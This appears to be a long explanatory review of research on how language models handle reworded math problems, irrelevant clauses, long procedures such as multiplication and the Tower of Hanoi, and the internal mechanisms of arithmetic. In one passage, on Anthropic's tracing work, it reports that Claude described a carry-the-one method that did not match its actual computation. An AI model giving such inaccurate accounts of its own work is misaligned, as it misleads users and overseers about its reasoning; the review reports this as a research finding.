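A drop may persist even when it is no longer significant. Gemma-2-9B, one of the five, still scored 5.5 points lower on the variants with one of the English formats. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% with the same format, partly because it often gave no answer at all, so its smaller gap is weak evidence that the drop disappeared. In the first experiment, 19 of the 20 models scored at least slightly lower on the variants. A small general decline is therefore quite likely, and the larger numbers would explain at least some of it.

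In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the decline is not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they defend a different standard. They argue that someone who truly understands a question should solve every version of it with new names, and that someone who does not should fail on all of them. Gemma-2-9B solved some renamed versions of a question and failed on others. Their point has some merit, because an unchanged average can hide this kind of inconsistency. But people also make occasional slips, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test their assumption that schoolchildren would be far more consistent.

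Długosz and colleagues did not test the problems with extra or irrelevant clauses, the four OpenAI models, or any model released since the original experiment. Their results weaken the claim that new names and numbers cause language models in general to fail, but they do not affect the most dramatic finding in *GSM-Symbolic*.

### Irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues got that finding by adding an irrelevant clause, which they call a "NoOp", short for "no operation". In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

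Every model did worse on such problems. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%, and this drop of more than 65 points made the paper famous. GPT-4o scored about 32 points lower than on the ordinary variants, and o1-preview about 15 points lower. The statistical objections don't apply here because Ivanova and colleagues found the decline significant for all 25 models.

In another problem, the task was to find what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is the total at the stated prices, 162 + 110 + 19 = 291 dollars, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. It calculated correctly and at some length, but it found last year's total. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) traced such failures in Llama-3.3-70B to the part of the network's computation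 that selects the operations.

Pattern matching would explain why a model subtracts whenever a problem mentions a smaller group, but it does not explain another result well. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. Copying the pattern of those solutions would have produced the right answer. Some weaker models improved considerably, but Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B hardly improved. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that, if anything, these two models were bad at matching patterns in the prompt.

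#### Are the clauses really irrelevant?

People usually mention things for a reason, so a reader might suppose that the small kiwis were meant to be left out. *GSM-Symbolic* includes a problem in which someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39, which is wrong on a strict reading but understandable given the word "if".

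*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation. Apple had not released the NoOp problems, so the post's author had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses and GPT-5.5 judge whether each was irrelevant. Only 117 of the 945 clauses passed. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could change the total. One clause that passed described a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem about fewer than 50.

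On the unfiltered problems, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original experiment. On the 117 problems that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. The GPT-4o version dated from August 2024, so newer models cannot fully explain the difference.

But the filter may have made the test too easy. The clauses most likely to mislead one language model are also the ones another is most likely to call ambiguous, so the filter may discard clauses that cause genuine mistakes along with those that make a question unfair. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses, while the first judge kept 12%. The two judges agreed only modestly, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero with the second judge's clauses. A better check would be to ask people to solve the same problems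 and see which clauses they ignore.

Other experiments suggest that smaller models have a real weakness. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes a test in which a program generates each problem as a network of quantities, so the experimenters know which quantities the answer depends on. Errors increased with the number of irrelevant statements, and faster when the solution required more steps. The extra statements led models to calculate the wrong quantities and made their arithmetic worse. Training on difficult examples of this kind made models more robust, which would be surprising if the failures came only from ambiguous questions.

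Irrelevant details have also lowered the accuracy of reasoning models, though by less. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that such details in Bengali word problems cut the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. The most harmful details gave quantities belonging to someone or something closely related to the subject of the question. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that irrelevant numbers misled two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, on Bengali problems from grades 6 to 8. Models are trained on much less Bengali than English, which may explain part of this weakness.

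### Problems with a changed condition

A more demanding test changes a detail that affects the answer and keeps almost everything else the same, as Ma and colleagues did with the Cognitive Reflection Test. For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 written puzzles in Chinese and changed one condition in each. In one puzzle, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km an hour, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, which differs by a single Chinese character, they drive away from each other and never meet.

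OpenAI's o1 solved 86.1% of the original puzzles and 29.9% of the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Extended thinking did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the altered puzzles. It solved 25.1% of them with extended thinking and 26.8% without.

A model might have treated the changed condition as a typing error and answered the original question instead. To check this, the researchers added a note saying that the problems were correct and should be read literally. The note raised o1's score on the altered puzzles to 41.0% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26.3%, so assumed typing errors account for only a small part of the failures.

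The size of the drop depends partly on how the researchers built the test. They chose originals that leading models could already solve, and 32 of the altered puzzles had no solution, which is unusual for schoolbook questions. GPT-4o marked the answers, although it solved only 21.3% of the altered puzzles itself. Even so, the problems were very easy, and the models were good at much harder mathematics in early 2025.

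### Pattern matching as an explanation

These experiments can show that a model's accuracy depends on something that should not matter, if the new problems are equally hard and the statistics account for repeated templates. They are much weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answers. A wrong answer to a reworded problem could come from a memorised solution, a slip in arithmetic or a different reading of the question. The Python prompts were informative because they removed arithmetic slips as a possible cause while keeping the problems the same.

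A correct answer also doesn't show whether a model understands the method or is matching a pattern. A model that had learned "subtract the known parts from the total" would solve every version of the toy problem, whatever the names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues would still call this pattern matching, since they accept that models match abstract reasoning steps as well as words. But as a pattern becomes more general, there is less difference between matching it and understanding the method. A schoolchild who learns to recognise such problems and apply the right method is doing something similar.

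Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a novel goal. On that definition, the useful measure is how far a problem can differ from familiar ones before a model fails, which varies by model. In 2024, Phi-2 had trouble with new numbers, while GPT-4o handled them easily but was often misled by an irrelevant clause.

The results also bear on whether models needed only more reasoning steps or a different kind of training. All 25 models in *GSM-Symbolic* wrote out their reasoning, but the small ones were still unreliable. The smaller losses of o1-preview on problems with irrelevant clauses fit the view that longer reasoning helps, but o1-preview was also trained differently from GPT-4o. Extra reasoning helps only if the model uses some of it to reread the question, and extended thinking made no clear difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the altered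 puzzles.

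## Controlled experiments with long procedures

Problems in GSM8K take at most eight steps, so they cannot show how models handle procedures with hundreds. Researchers study longer procedures with tasks such as long multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, in which every step is easy and only the number of steps grows. Under the System 1 account, a model cannot check its own work, so its mistakes should go uncorrected and its accuracy should fall as the task gets longer. According to a well-known argument, no amount of training can prevent this in a model that writes one token after another.

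### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument at a debate in March 2023. If each token has probability e of taking the answer off every path to a correct one, and these errors are independent and permanent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In posts that the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun accepted that training can reduce e but denied that it can eliminate the problem. He wanted models that stay fluent without being autoregressive, that is, without producing text one token at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows that he still held this view in September 2025.

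The formula works equally well for the steps of a calculation. If each step is right with probability p, the chance of success falls to 50% after

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, by the same arithmetic, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the improvement would look trivial in a test of single steps.

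Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and questions its three assumptions: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

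The argument depends mainly on the assumption that errors are permanent. A reply in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observed that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Suppose a model goes wrong at 1% of steps but, once wrong, has a 10% chance of repairing the mistake at each later step. Its chance of being on the right track levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 91%, however long the task. Without repairs, its chance of still being right after 693 steps would be about 0.1%.

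Models do make such repairs, though not reliably. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained ones. On tests that reward step-by-step computation, the reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often. But their recovery rate on one of these tests, VisualPuzzles, was only 23.0%. On LogiQA2, a test of logic, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher.

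### Multiplication and logic puzzles in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that models fail on longer procedures. It tested models on multiplication, on a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and on logic puzzles in which clues such as "the Englishman lives in the red house" determine who lives where. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, mostly from Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025).

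| Task | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Two three-digit numbers | 59% |
| Multiplication | Two four-digit numbers | 4% |
| Logic puzzle | Two houses, two attributes each | 100% |
| Logic puzzle | Four houses, four attributes each | 10% |
| Logic puzzle | Five houses, five attributes each | 0% |

Compounding errors alone would not produce so steep a decline in multiplication accuracy. The school method needs 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 16 for two four-digit numbers. If independent errors in those products were the cause, accuracy would fall from 59% on the smaller problems to about 39% on the larger ones, which is ten times the actual figure.

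Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on the problem sizes it had trained on, which included three digits by three and four digits by two, but it got only 2% right on four digits by three. Training on fully written-out solutions produced the same pattern. So did training for much longer, which cost $50,000 with answers alone and $40,000 with written steps. A smaller model that they trained from scratch with one token per digit also failed, so the way numbers are split into tokens did not explain the problem.

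To find where the written solutions went wrong, they compared each intermediate value with the correct one. In 7 × 49, the correct working is 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. A model that carries 5 has made a local error. If it then correctly adds 28 and 5 to get 33, the mistake has propagated. If it writes 34 anyway, it has reached the correct value despite a mistake in the calculation, which they called a restoration error.

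Propagated mistakes were usually more common than local ones, as expected if errors compound. But when the models multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of their correct final answers followed working with at least one error, so those answers cannot have depended on every written step. Dziri and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised the answers. They also found that the models got more problems right when the necessary sub-calculations had appeared often in training, and concluded that the models matched fragments of familiar calculations and had not learned the general method.

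They also proved that errors compound when a model applies the same operation repeatedly. If ε is the chance of an error at each step and c is the largest possible chance of recovering from one, accuracy on very long tasks can be at most c/(c + ε). They assumed that c is tiny because a calculation with the wrong number gives the right result only by luck. With ε at 1% and c at 0.01%, the limit is about 1%. A model that goes back and checks its work can have a much larger c, so the proof allows it high accuracy.

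Later models could multiply longer numbers. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, told the University of Waterloo that GPT-4o had trouble with four-digit multiplication, while o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. Small transformers still have difficulty learning the task. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that models with two to 12 layers multiplied four-digit numbers with less than 1% accuracy.

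### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In June 2025 a group at Apple that included several of the researchers behind *GSM-Symbolic* tested whether reasoning models had overcome the problem. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks.
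- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to change sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It used 25 samples for each puzzle and size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a program.

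On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but they wrote less near the size at which they began to fail completely, although they had plenty of tokens left. The decline was most pronounced in o3-mini. On easy puzzles, Claude's thinking often reached the solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones, while on the hardest it tended to settle on an early wrong attempt.

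Giving the models the solution method hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were bad at carrying out logical steps, since following a method should need much less computation than discovering one.

The positions of the first mistakes fit poorly with a constant risk of error per move. If the risk were constant, the first 50 moves would be equally safe with 10 disks or 12, but Claude sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. It solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples.

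### The dispute over the puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the Apple group had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. Lawsen was right on one point: River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and the group had marked models wrong for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from their revised paper, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

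Another objection concerned the length of the answers. In a replication by someone else, a model had broken off a Tower of Hanoi solution, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At about 10 tokens a move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while a 13-disk solution takes 82,000 and does not. Shojaee and colleagues therefore removed towers of more than 12 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, when the move list takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. The drop in reasoning tokens is consistent with that suggestion, but early stopping does not explain why, on an eight-disk tower, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 or 50.

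Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, with too few trials for firm statistics. Claude Opus wrote most of his comment, which needed corrections, including one to its token estimate. Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. This objection is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, a standard programming exercise. But a model that can write the correct program evidently has the method available, so its errors in the move list are more likely to come from carrying out the method.

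Critics had also blamed random sampling, since a model that draws each token at random will eventually draw a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. It solved no eight-disk puzzles, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of them and failed completely at nine disks. Random sampling was therefore not the main cause of the failures. Errors could still have compounded, though, because the most probable token can be wrong at some steps.

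Their defence of the experiment in which they supplied the method is less convincing. To show that the Tower of Hanoi was not a special case, they repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping. But the method they supplied this time tries every move and backtracks from dead ends. Following it requires a search that may be much longer than the solution, so this version is a poor test of whether a model can carry out a known plan.

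### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no search. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99, and then named one or more words at a time. The model had to add the values of the named words to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. Adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) makes it −39.

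In the basic version, the model received one word per turn and had to reply immediately with the new total. All except the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes carrying over could not alone explain the decline. To find the cause, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more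 new errors the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It apparently happens because the models have learned to continue text in the same vein.

Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption and makes accuracy lower than that assumption would predict. But it disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have processed each turn afresh. Hiding most of the earlier turns from an ordinary model also improved its accuracy, which supports the second explanation. Telling models to check their previous total had mixed results, partly because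 they made mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, none of the large models they tested handled more than six. With thinking, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result implies roughly one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps. Because adding a list of numbers is within TC⁰, the researchers also tested multiplying chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which theorists believe is outside it. Thinking made a large difference here too, and without written steps no model could reliably multiply even two matrices.

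### Retests in 2026

Newer experiments have given a better account of why accuracy drops so suddenly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts. They supposed that attention picks up a little irrelevant information from each token, and that the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. In their formula, r measures the noise and q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

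1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If r is 1/10,000, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Accuracy under this error model therefore stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, which could look like a collapse of reasoning even though the language model uses the same method throughout.

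The new formula fitted nearly all the tasks, including multiplication and a Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels and an explicit rule for choosing each move. Assuming independent errors gave a poor fit. The new formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until the researchers made the model follow one prescribed method. A good fit to accuracy scores is only indirect evidence about attention, which the researchers did not measure. But they also used the idea to reduce errors, by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and every digit has a label for its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary prompt.

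Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, retested two of the Apple puzzles on newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2. They supplied an efficient strategy and requested each move separately, so that the prompt contained no earlier mistakes. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. When errors are this rare and scattered, asking for each move several times and taking the most common answer removes nearly all of them. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a similar system to complete a Tower of Hanoi task of about a million steps without an error, which would be practically impossible if errors could not be corrected.

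Voting worked less well on Checker Jumping. The models were almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. In those errors, they usually chose the right move but miscopied the board. o4-mini tended to leave out one checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. When most attempts contain the same mistake, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

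Pushkin and Abbé got past these steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. They discarded predictions that contradicted the moves already made and combined the rest with predictions from the previous position. With 13 checkers of each colour, a puzzle of 195 moves, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero with simple voting to 76%, while token use rose from about 1.5 million per solution to 7 million. Both methods used the same network, but in Pushkin and Abbé's method an outside program decided when its answers needed rechecking.

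## Measurements inside the network during arithmetic and word problems

Accuracy scores measure how often a model is wrong but give only indirect evidence of why. Raju and Netrapalli, for instance, attributed errors in long calculations to noise in attention, which they did not measure. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can record every number the network computes while producing an answer, and change those numbers to see the effect. They now have a fairly detailed account of how models add, a plausible explanation of why small models fail to learn multiplication, and a likely location in the network for the mistakes that irrelevant clauses cause.

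Most of this work examines the residual stream, a long list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its output. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that researchers fit to predict something, such as the answer to a problem. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network might not use it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses it. Researchers run the model on two prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", copy part of the activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

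### How models add two numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered directly, and their accuracy ranged from 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B to 98.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the residual stream represented a number a approximately as a combination of these quantities:

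a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity is the size of the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a dial hand that makes one full turn every T numbers. When T is 10, the hand points the same way for 6, 36 and 96, so its position gives the last digit. When T is 2, its position shows whether the number is odd or even.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the dial for 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at 180°, or 5. On the dial for 100, each unit is 3.6°, and 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, or 95. The dial for 100 would be enough if the network were perfectly precise, but an error of 2° would turn 95 into a neighbouring number. The dial for 10 tolerates errors of almost 18°, so it can supply the exact last digit while the dial for 100 supplies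 the rough size.

When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads copy them to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 compute angles that represent the sum, and later layers convert these into a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activations for a number with values calculated from a formula based on such angles. The model behaved almost as it had before, which is good evidence that it uses the angles. They could not determine how the feed-forward networks combine the angles for the two numbers. The formula also worked less well for integer division and for multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

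Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama-3 models, and described the process quite differently. They looked at individual neurons, the units of a feed-forward network. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream by making certain next tokens more likely. In the middle and later layers of Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each of the four arithmetic operations.

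Most of these neurons followed a rough rule. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, such a rule leaves 31 candidates. A second rule for results ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a third could pick out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons that followed one kind of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of only 29 percentage points from 95%, because other rules still favoured the right answer. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant rules on average than those it got right, but the rules' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

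The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is in effect responding to the position of the dial for 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the most important neurons in GPT-J responded with the same periods as the dials. The accounts differ mainly on whether the whole process is one algorithm or a collection of rules, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that adding angles may be only one of several methods the models use.

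Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar division in a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The same 6-and-9 component was active when the model predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced it with the component for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

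When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to calculate without such guidance. Wason and Evans saw something similar in people who justified their choice of cards with reasoning that had not led to that choice. However, the mismatch is between the calculation and an explanation written after the answer, which could not affect the result as a chain of thought can. The tracing method also captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

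### Why small transformers fail to learn multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two transformers of the same design, with two layers of four attention heads. Both had to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. The first trained on 80,800 problems and their answers and got less than 1% of products right.

The researchers first trained the second model on problems with written steps before each answer. For 12 × 34, these would be the partial products 48 and 360 and their total, 408. After each pass through the training data, the researchers deleted another eight tokens from the beginning of the steps, until none were left. The model then answered 100% of the test problems correctly without writing any steps.

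To see what the first model failed to learn, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that 47 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4. The digits of the product are then

sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = the last digit of tₖ

rₖ = tₖ with its last digit removed

Here sₖ is the sum for column k, tₖ is sₖ plus the carry from the previous column, cₖ is the digit to write and rₖ is the carry to the next column. There is no carry into column 0. For 47 × 36, the calculation goes as follows.

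| Column k | Products | Column sum sₖ | Carry in | Running sum tₖ | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 | 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 1692. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the last digit depends on a single multiplication, and the first digit can usually be estimated from the leading digits of the factors. But the fourth digit from the right depends on ten multiplications, which involve all eight input digits.

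The first model quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later learned the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between. About 81% of its digits were correct, and this did not improve when Bai and colleagues extended training from 13 passes through the data to 60. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found a similar U-shaped pattern across digit positions. They argue that models first learn shortcuts that depend on few input tokens, then add more complex ones, and never learn the multiplication algorithm.

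The second model had learned something closer to the algorithm. In its first layer, attention heads at different positions each picked out a pair of digits, one from each factor, and the network stored their product at that position. To write a digit of the answer, the model used heads in the second layer to collect the products for the relevant columns. A linear probe could read the running sum from this model much more accurately than from the first. In the first model, changing an input digit often had little effect on middle digits of the answer that should have depended on it.

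Bai and colleagues then repaired the ordinary training by adding a term to its objective:

loss = loss on the answer's tokens + λ × average squared error in predicting tₖ

The constant λ sets the weight of the new term, which rewards the second layer for representing the running sum in a form that a weighted sum can recover. With this addition and no written steps, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. The architecture was therefore adequate for four-digit numbers, which is consistent with the problem being in TC⁰. The result supports the strong reading's claim that the objective was at fault, but not its claim that the architecture was. The fix is narrow, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had to know which intermediate quantity the model needed, and nobody could supply that hint for an unsolved problem.

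#### Digits in a grid

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependency, meaning that each output digit depends on many distant input digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) attributes it instead to writing the digits in one line. In the layout that children learn at school, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

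Wei placed two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and filled each cell with the product of the two digits that meet there. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, all four cells contain 1. The values then move diagonally into the first column, where they add up to 1, 2 and 1. A 2 becomes 0 and carries 1 to the next place, so the column reads 1001, which is binary for 9. Every update depends only on a cell and its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of up to six bits and then correctly multiplied every pair in the test, including numbers 4,096 bits long.

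Wei is right that the dependency comes from the format as well as the task, but the grid changes more than the layout. It already contains all the single-digit products, so the network only has to add and carry. The network was also given the correct next state after each step in training, and it applied its rule 4,106 times to the longest numbers, whereas a transformer answering directly has a fixed number of layers. Small transformers given the same grid learned a single step perfectly but failed when repeating it on larger grids. Bai and colleagues' explanation still holds for a language model that reads digits in a line and answers directly. Wei tested only binary numbers, and decimal carrying would need a more complex encoding.

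### Four stages in a word problem

To solve a word problem, a model must choose the calculation before carrying it out. Qu and Gomes looked for this process in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They took a sequence of stages from psychological accounts of how people solve such problems, then checked whether the residual stream changed in the same order. For the problem about Janet's ducks, the stages are as follows.

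| Stage | What the network would represent | Complete by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | An amount produced, two amounts used, the rest sold at a price | 22 |
| Plan | (x − y − z) × u | 36 |
| Operands | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 |
| Computation | 18 | 80 |

Linear probes at the position just before a direct answer detected three of the stages. At layer 22, a probe's accuracy at detecting names and objects from the story fell from 78% to 53%, close to guessing, while the operations became easier to detect. The numbers became readable at layer 40. The final answer became readable gradually after that, with probe accuracy reaching 93% at the last layer.

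No simple probe could detect the plan, because many equivalent formulas express the same plan. Qu and Gomes instead used pairs of problems that differed by one extra operation, and copied the activity for the simpler question into the run on the harder one. Copying before layer 22 had its full effect on the probability of the answer. By layer 36, the effect had fallen to 21%, presumably because the model had already extracted its plan from the question.

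The probe results describe only the problems that the model could solve directly. It got 24.1% right when it answered directly, compared with 95.0% when it wrote a chain of thought. Even when the operands were in place halfway through the network, the remaining 40 layers were often not enough to finish the calculation. The model did write out its steps in the patching experiments on the plan.

#### Where irrelevant clauses cause errors

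Adding an irrelevant clause (a NoOp) lowered this model's accuracy to 78.0% when it wrote out its steps. Qu and Gomes also wrote clauses that used the same numbers in a harmless description. They took problems that the model solved with the harmless clause but failed with the NoOp, and copied the activity from the harmless version into the failed run. Copying it before layer 22 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 this had only a tenth of the effect. The error therefore arises while the model is planning its operations, before it has filled in the numbers.

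They then searched layers 23 to 36 for attention heads that took in information from the irrelevant clause. They found 163 heads that made the model more likely to begin using the irrelevant number in its solution, and 134 that made this less likely. Doubling the output of the 134 heads throughout the solution corrected 51% of the wrong answers.

Doubling a similar number of random heads from other layers corrected 19%, so the gain from choosing the right heads was about 32 points. Doubling the 163 heads that favoured the irrelevant number corrected 33%, which does not fit a simple division into helpful and harmful heads. The result shows where the weakness is, but doubling heads is not yet a practical remedy. The researchers selected the heads using the same pool of failures on which they tested the repair, so it might work less well on new problems.

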